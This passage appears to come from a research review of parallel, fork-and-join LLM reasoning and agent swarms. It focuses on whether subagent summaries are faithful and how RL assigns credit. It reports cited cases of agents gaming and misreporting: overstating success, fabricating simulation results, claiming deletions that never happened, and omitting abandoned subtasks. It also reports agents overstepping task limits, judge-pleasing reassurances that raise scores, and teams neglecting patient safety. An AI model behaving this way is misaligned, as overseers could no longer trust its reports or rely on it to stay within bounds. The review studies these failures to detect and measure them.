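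The words in a summary could also drift from their ordinary meaning, because the child and parent threads share weights and train together. "Verified" might come to mean "probably right". A parent that had learned the new meaning would still interpret the summary correctly, but a person reading it would be misled. This is only a possibility, but an outcome reward would not prevent it.

The pressure is worse when a language model judges the result, because a reassuring message can raise the score by itself. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Qwen-AgentWorld in which a model that predicted the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success. Its judge's scores went up, but its predictions were no more accurate. According to *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot also uses model judges in training, including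 for search agents, and uses several alternative scoring guides to make the judges harder to exploit.

**Silence from failed threads.** A failed child in APR returns no solution path. This isn't false, but how much the parent should conclude from it depends on how well the child searched. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a branch of the puzzle contains a solution. If children find an existing solution 80% of the time, the chance that one remains after a silent return is

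(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

If they find it only 40% of the time, the chance is about 20%, and searching the branch again may be worthwhile. The child would get no reward for inventing a path, since the reward depends on whether the final arithmetic is correct. But the child is also unlikely to learn to explain its failures, because the traces Pan and colleagues used for the cold start contain no examples of such explanations.

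In Parallel-R1 and NPR, the parent can still read the threads' full text and take the right result from it, so an inaccurate summary may not lower the reward. None of the rewards tested in Parallel-R1 depends on whether the summary matches the threads.

Kimi's subagents stay frozen while the orchestrator trains, so they can't learn to skew their reports to suit it or develop a private code with it. They keep their existing reporting habits. The orchestrator could learn to request evidence or discount certain kinds of report if that improved its results.

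Training still puts some pressure on the subagents' reports, because the orchestrator writes their instructions. Early in training, the orchestrator also receives a bonus for finished subtasks. If the training software uses a subagent's own message to decide whether a subtask is finished, the orchestrator could increase its bonus by choosing tasks that subagents readily report as done.

### Direct evidence: a few printed examples

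No published work seems to measure how often thread summaries are accurate or complete in a model trained to fork and join. Papers on these systems mostly report answer accuracy, fork rates and token counts.

A summary can misdescribe what its threads did. In both the late Parallel-R1 answer about number bases and the example from Qian and colleagues, the summary reported a confirmation although the threads had done no real check. These two answers were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is.

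Wu and colleagues remark more favorably that in NPR's correct answers, at least one thread reaches a valid result and the verification block preserves it. This is nearly true by definition, since an answer that lost the valid result would usually be wrong and so would not be counted. It would be more useful to know how often the model keeps a valid result across all the problems where some thread found one.

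### Indirect evidence on accuracy

More is known about agents that report on their own work. These agents mostly work alone, and nobody trained them to write for a parent thread, so findings about them are only indirect evidence about joins.

Yang, He and colleagues compared 435 work reports from a random sample of coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.2%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code skipped every command it was supposed to run because each one began with a comment.

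The 37.2% is a rate per report, and a report can contain many claims. If one claim in 20 were unfaithful, and the errors were independent, a report with nine claims would have a 37% chance of containing at least one. A thread summary with a single result has fewer claims that could be unfaithful. The coding agents' reports also described files and running software, which are harder to keep track of than a short piece of mathematics.

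Agents sometimes invent results. In *KISS* (May 2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues asked coding agents to simulate the flow of a Chinese river with two linked scientific programs. The agents normally had a package of tested tools, instructions and remedies for common errors. In a test without the package, six models each had ten attempts at the same river basin. Agents running Kimi Coding and Qwen3 Coder+ generated synthetic river flows and presented them as output from the simulation.

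The paper doesn't give the number of fabricated runs, so the rate is unknown. It is still relevant to the swarm because the Kimi coding agent in the study runs on K2.5, the model that Moonshot's subagents were based on. A subagent that fabricated a run would send its orchestrator plausible numbers with no sign that the simulation had never run. It is unknown whether the swarm's subagents do this. They have different tools and instructions, and usually work on smaller tasks.

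*AgentDecept* (2026) describes similar behavior in agents under pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota while cleaning out an email account and deleted nothing, yet reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. Such reports don't establish that the agent intended to deceive. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes a check for false claims of success and likewise says that the check can show that a report was false, but not that the agent knew it was.

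### Indirect evidence on completeness

Another agent in *AgentDecept* did what the thread in the circle problem might do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some items to a Spotify account and remove others. It completed the additions but gave up on the removals after reading a notice that threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and listed only the additions. A reviewer who checked each statement in that list against the log would find no errors, and would have to compare the report with the original request to notice the omission.

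A summary can also leave out a thread's doubts. Research on chain-of-thought faithfulness examines whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. A thread's summary is easier to check, because researchers can compare it with the thread's text. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave agents false information through their tools and read the available reasoning. Some agents questioned the information and even mentioned the correct value, but still gave the user the false one, rarely with a warning. If a child thread did this, its parent would receive the wrong result without the doubt.

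Studies of compaction, in which a single agent replaces its earlier history with a summary and continues, show that incomplete summaries can make agents fail tasks. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), every task came from a run that had succeeded without compaction. With compaction, agents solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer. Some of the loss may be chance, since an agent that solves a task once can fail the next time. *CompAct-Bench* also found that a summary could leave out facts or change the meaning of what it kept, so a thread's summary could present a guess as a finding.

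Limits on what an agent may do seem especially easy to lose in a summary. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents crossed the boundaries of their task in 87% of runs when the summary left those boundaries out, and in none when it kept them. One summary kept the goal of restoring a service and the version to restore, but left out the instruction to wait for the release owner's approval. The paper attributes such omissions to the way people and models naturally describe progress, in terms of what has been done and what comes next, which leaves little room for what must not happen. A failed check could be easy to lose for a similar reason, since it doesn't move the work forward.

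### Indirect evidence on influence

The experiment by Yang, Song and colleagues comes closest to testing a join. They asked 14 models to summarize three named documents. The models could call a subagent, which returned a five-sentence summary of a document but not its text. The researchers replaced one main claim in the subagent's summary with a false one. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer described the design as based on convolution instead of attention.

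The models repeated the false claim in their own answers 40.1% of the time on average, ranging from 22.5% to 61.4%. This isn't always a mistake, because a model that doesn't know a document can do little except trust the subagent. But even on items the models answered correctly without help, they gave the false claim instead 26.8% of the time. In a harder test with questions about long documents, they adopted the false claim in 94.7% of cases. When told to verify what the tools returned, the models adopted false claims less often, with little loss of accuracy when the returns were correct.

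False reports can therefore strongly influence a model, at least one that has only been prompted to use subagents. Reinforcement learning could reduce this influence if false reports were common enough in training to lower the reward. The problem may persist in stronger models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an Anthropic system card, a document published with a model, as acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

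Helpers' reports can also have too little influence on the orchestrator. The scoring guide in *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, lists as a common failure waiting for helpers and then ignoring what they return. This wastes time and tokens, however good the reports were.

### Summaries trained by reinforcement learning

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a single agent to write its own summaries, which makes it the closest method to a trained join. When the context window is almost full, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary and its last few steps. The reward for the final task also applies to the summary. The researchers decided against a separate reward for the summary's quality because a hand-designed measure might miss details that matter for the next steps.

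One experiment, run before training, kept the working agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The agent solved 49.0% of 200 programming tasks with the worst of three summarizers and 55.5% with the best, a difference of 13 tasks. So an outcome reward carries some information about summaries. Training the whole system raised one model's score from 50.5% to 56.0%, but it also improved how the model did the work, so the gain doesn't measure how much the summaries improved. A summary can also be useful without being accurate in every respect.

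The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) suggests a more specific reward, based on whether the combined result contains the key fact needed for the next decision. In the circle problem, that fact would be the count of 31. This would reward completeness directly, but someone has to identify the key fact in each training example. The survey also describes current methods of combining results as uncalibrated, meaning they don't track how likely each subagent's claims are to be true.

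### Tests that would settle the question

Researchers could split each summary into separate claims and check whether the thread's log supports each one. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a method that checks each entry of an agent's summary against evidence from its environment and deletes unsupported entries. A detector built by Yang, He and colleagues scored 93.1%, averaged over the two classes, at classifying reports as faithful or unfaithful. That was about 13 points higher than simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims.

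Removing false statements from a summary doesn't restore what it left out, so completeness needs a separate test. Before reading the summary, a reviewer could list the thread's failed checks, contradictions and abandoned steps, then count how many of the important ones the summary includes. A second test could compare the parent's decisions when it continues from the summary with those it makes from the full thread. If they often differ, the summary probably left out something important.

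For threads that use tools, the log must include what the tools did, because a reader could not detect a made-up simulation from the agent's account alone. In their validation runs, Li, Zhu and colleagues compared the agents' reported results with raw log files to confirm that the simulation had run and the numbers matched.

**Alter or delete a summary.** To measure influence, researchers could change a result in the summary and let the parent continue many times. They would also need reruns with the original summary, because a model's answers vary anyway:

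influence = P(answer changes after the edit) − P(answer changes without an edit)

If the answer changes in 75% of runs with the altered summary and in 30% with the original, the influence is 45 percentage points. Adding a true but missing fact to the summary, such as the failed check, would show whether the parent uses warnings well.

When the parent can also read the full threads, researchers should edit the summary and the threads separately:

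| What the researchers change | Parent relies on the summary | Parent relies on the threads |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
| Threads only | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
| Both | Answer changes | Answer changes |

Deleting one thread's result to measure its influence could give too low an estimate if another thread contains the same reasoning. Qian and colleagues found such duplication in most of the pairs they examined. Researchers would have to remove the duplicates together as well as one at a time.

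To measure the effect of reinforcement learning on the summaries, the model from the end of the cold start and the fully trained model should both summarize the same stored threads. If each model summarized its own threads, a change in the summaries might only reflect easier or better-organized threads. Detecting a fall in unfaithful summaries from 10% to 5% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 430 summaries from each model.

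Researchers could also swap the parent threads of the trained model and an earlier version, so that each parent reads summaries written by the other version's child threads. If the trained child's summaries help the trained parent but confuse the earlier one, the trained parent and child may have developed a private code. Researchers should report results separately for correct and incorrect final answers, because an outcome reward reinforces every summary in a successful run, including the false ones.

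Countdown would be the easiest task to start with. After the first move in a four-number puzzle, only 48 paths remain, so a program can instantly check whether a child thread that reported nothing missed a solution. Pan and colleagues have released their code, model and data. Moonshot has published the final weights for the Kimi swarm, but a comparison across training would also require the orchestrator from before PARL and the frozen subagents it trained with.

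## Which parts are trained, and where the plan and its goals sit

Training can make a child thread's reports more reliable only if the reward updates the child. The systems differ in whether it does, and in how much of the parent's text a child can read.

| System | Whose text the reward updates | What a child can read at the start |
|---|---|---|
| ThreadWeaver, NPR | Parent and all threads, with one shared score | Everything the parent has written so far |
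| APR, AsyncThink | Parent and children, with one shared score | The parent's message, plus general instructions in AsyncThink |
| Kimi K2.5 swarm | Orchestrator only | A system prompt and a task, both from the orchestrator |

Like Moonshot, Chi and colleagues exclude returned text from the parent's update because the parent didn't write it. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the companies don't disclose in their public documentation whether they use reinforcement learning to train the coordination.

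### When a wrong thread earns a reward

Suppose a parent has to find the smallest prime factor of 221 and starts three threads. The first tests 2, 3, 5 and 7 and correctly rules them out. The second tests 11 and wrongly reports that it divides 221. The third tests 13 and finds 13 × 17 = 221. The parent computes 11 × 20 = 220, which leaves a remainder of 1, so it discards the false report and answers 13.

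If half the answers in the group are correct, this attempt has an advantage of +1. With a shared score, the faulty division also gets +1. In another attempt, the parent might use the false result and answer 11. All three threads would then get −1, including the two that were right.

Lian and colleagues nevertheless show that sharing the score is mathematically sound. A run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so its logarithm is a sum:

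log π(run) = Σₘ log π(pieceₘ | the text before it)

Training changes the log-probability of the run in proportion to the run's advantage, so every piece gets the same advantage. Averaged over many runs, this gives the correct policy gradient (the direction that raises the average reward fastest).

An outcome reward corrects a child thread's mistakes only to the extent that they affect the final result. Suppose the 11 thread errs half the time, the parent catches half of its errors, and nothing else goes wrong. Runs without the error always succeed and runs with it succeed half the time, for an average of 75%. Runs with the error therefore score 25 points below average, so training discourages the mistake even though half the runs with the error still earn the reward. If the parent caught every error, both kinds of run would succeed equally often, and the reward would do nothing to improve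 the thread's division.

### Scoring the threads separately

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built NPR) introduces LEAD-RL, a method for web research that tries to correct the sign of each subagent's score. It trains one model as both the main agent and its subagents. A judge model reads each subagent's report along with the subagent's assignment, its search results and the reference answer, but not the main agent's answer. It then labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report can't receive a negative score, a harmful one can't receive a positive score, and a neutral one keeps the team's score. If the judge's confidence is below 0.8, the report counts as neutral.

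Applied to the factoring example, with the correct reports labeled helpful, the methods give these signs:

| Method | What the parent does | Parent | Thread for 2 to 7 (right) | Thread for 11 (wrong) | Thread for 13 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared score | Catches the error | + | + | + | + |
| Shared score | Misses the error | − | − | − | − |
| Orchestrator only | Catches the error | + | none | none | none |
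| Orchestrator only | Misses the error | − | none | none | none |
| LEAD-RL | Catches the error | + | + | 0 | + |
| LEAD-RL | Misses the error | − | 0 | − | 0 |

Wu, Liu and colleagues compared all three on BrowseComp, starting from the same supervised model:

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
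| Main agent only, subagents frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Both roles, shared score | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

With a shared score, helpful reports became rarer and harmful ones slightly more common, as expected from the credit problem. With LEAD-RL, helpful reports became more common and harmful ones rarer. However, LEAD-RL also used a judge's labels to guide training, so its better labels may partly reflect the model learning to satisfy the judge.

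The differences in accuracy are small. BrowseComp has roughly 1,300 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and LEAD-RL finished only one point above the supervised model. The critical path changed more, falling by 39% although the reward had no term for speed. Training the main agent alone brought no improvement here, which is mild evidence against freezing the subagents. However, Moonshot's orchestrator did improve in training, with a much larger model and a different reward.

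A thread's contribution can also be measured by removing it. In the run where the parent relied on the false report, deleting that report would probably have led to the right answer, so the 11 thread gets a negative score. In the run where the parent caught the error, deleting the report changes nothing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) recommends this kind of credit to counter free-riding, where an agent collects the shared reward without contributing. Rerunning long texts for every agent takes too much compute, so the method uses comparisons that need less, often built from text it has already sampled.

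If two threads find the same result, scoring each by the effect of removing it gives both a zero. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) avoids this by using the Shapley value, which averages a thread's contribution over all combinations of the other threads. Three threads form eight combinations, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024, so scoring a large swarm would have to rely on a sample of them.

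The parent's decision to fork is harder still to score. Once the parent has forked, the run doesn't show how the same text would have continued in a single thread. Other answers to the question don't show this either, because they usually differ before the fork too. The survey concludes that the effect of forking can't be identified from ordinary runs unless researchers sometimes try both choices from the same point or make further assumptions. As of May 2026, it had found no method that gives credit for a decision *not* to fork.

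### One agent or several

Chi and colleagues define an agent as a model that performs actions one after another, much like a processor core. By that definition, every thread is an agent, even if all the threads share the same weights. But "agent" often means something that chooses actions to pursue a goal, and in that sense it is less clear how many agents a forking model contains.

There is a good case for counting the threads as one. They have the same weights, so any general habits the parent learned in training, such as caution or honesty, are available to the children too. The whole run gets a single reward, so no thread can increase its reward at another's expense. The parent writes the plan, and the children carry it out. The derivation by Lian and colleagues fits this view, since it treats all the threads as the output of a single policy.

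The argument for treating the threads as several agents starts from their separate contexts. Threads with the same goal can still work against each other if their contexts contain different information. The standard model for this in decision theory is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, in which several agents share one reward but each has its own observations. The shared reward removes conflicts of interest, but the agents still have to coordinate.

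Suppose a user asks for the cheapest new laptop, and the orchestrator tells a subagent to find the cheapest laptop at a certain shop. The subagent follows this instruction and returns a refurbished laptop, because the orchestrator didn't say it had to be new. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which trains a lead agent and its subagents jointly from one model, stresses clear prompts because they are the subagents' main source of instruction. A subagent can also misread a prompt that contains everything it needs.

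The case for describing the system as several agents is stronger when the subagents are frozen copies of the model. The subagents in *Kimi K2.5* learned their habits in earlier training for other tasks, and they get their goals from what the orchestrator writes. The user's full request may appear only in the orchestrator's context.

ThreadWeaver is therefore closest to a single agent, since each thread continues the parent's own text and trains with it. The Kimi swarm is closest to a group. Several experiments could test this:

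- **Replace the children with another model of similar ability.** If the team did just as well, the parent would look like a manager of separate agents. A sharp drop would suggest that the shared weights or joint training matter.
- **Plant a problem just outside a child's subtask.** A child that reports it, as the parent would have, is acting on the overall goal and not only on its assignment.
- **Give one agent and a team a task with two conflicting goals.** If the team is in effect one agent, it should strike about the same balance between them.

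### Diffusion of responsibility in a team of identical models

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports the last of these comparisons. It follows up on *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues), which found that agents trained to behave well individually can still act badly as a group.

The team had one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model in separate contexts. The manager divided the work into eight modules and assigned one to each coder. They shared a folder, but the coders couldn't message one another. The researchers compared this team with a single agent on the same task, with about 30 runs for each model and set-up.

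In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases would therefore cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the goals. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. The other task was a news recommender that had to balance getting views against avoiding misinformation, and its safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

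| Model | Team's shortfall in safety, sepsis | Team's shortfall in safety, news |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so how a model behaves when working alone poorly predicts how a team of its copies will behave. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and smaller for most other models.

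Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's log and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix that harm. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Averaged over the five models, the single agent's lead was 24.1 points. Controlling for the three behaviors reduced it to 3.9, so they account for 84% of the lead. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviors but did not assign them, so even the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

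They also tried to close the gap by changing the team:

| Set-up | Gain in safety over the basic team, sepsis | Gain in safety over the basic team, news |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

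The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could edit any file. Combining the lead with the specification worked most reliably, though it closed only about two-thirds of the gap on news. The specification barely changed how often agents tested or noticed harm, so it probably made their individual decisions more cautious. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

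These agents were ready-made Claude models in a structure the researchers built by hand. They had not learned to fork, and they had not been trained as a team with reinforcement learning. The findings are most relevant to the Kimi swarm, which also has separate contexts, assigned roles and shared files. They are less relevant to ThreadWeaver, whose parent and threads share much more of their text. Training on the team's final result might teach a parent to check the team's work as a whole, but only if the reward covers the safety goal.

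The study shows that identical weights are not enough to make a team decide as one agent would, but not that separate contexts are the reason. A single agent told to write only one module might also ignore the rest, and staying within an assignment is often what a user wants. Giving one agent the same eight assignments in turn, in a single context, would test whether the separate contexts or the narrow assignments are responsible.

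### What a human reader gains and loses

Forking makes part of a model's plan easier to read. In ordinary reasoning, a model may pursue a subgoal without stating it, but a forking model usually writes an outline or a message before a thread starts. In APR, the child thread receives only that message, so a reader knows exactly what information it had. However, the assignment doesn't reliably show what work a thread did. In ThreadWeaver's example about the zeros of 42!, the outlines gave the two threads different jobs, but each thread did both jobs.

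When the threads' full text returns to the parent, as in ThreadWeaver, one transcript contains all the written reasoning. Lian and colleagues suggest that a later version could return only what the parent needs, which would save context but leave that transcript incomplete. In APR, AsyncThink and the Kimi swarm, no single transcript contains all the reasoning. A full K2.6 swarm would leave 301 logs, one for the orchestrator and one for each of the 300 subagents, plus any files they saved.

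The survey proposes recording such a run as a graph that links every fork, message, tool call and join to the events it depended on, and provides a machine-readable format for the graph. A reader could then trace a decision back to the reports behind it without searching every log.

Some failures don't appear in any single log. In the sepsis experiment, a coder's log could show a module finished exactly as assigned. A reader would have to check all nine logs to find out that nobody had tested the whole program on patient data.
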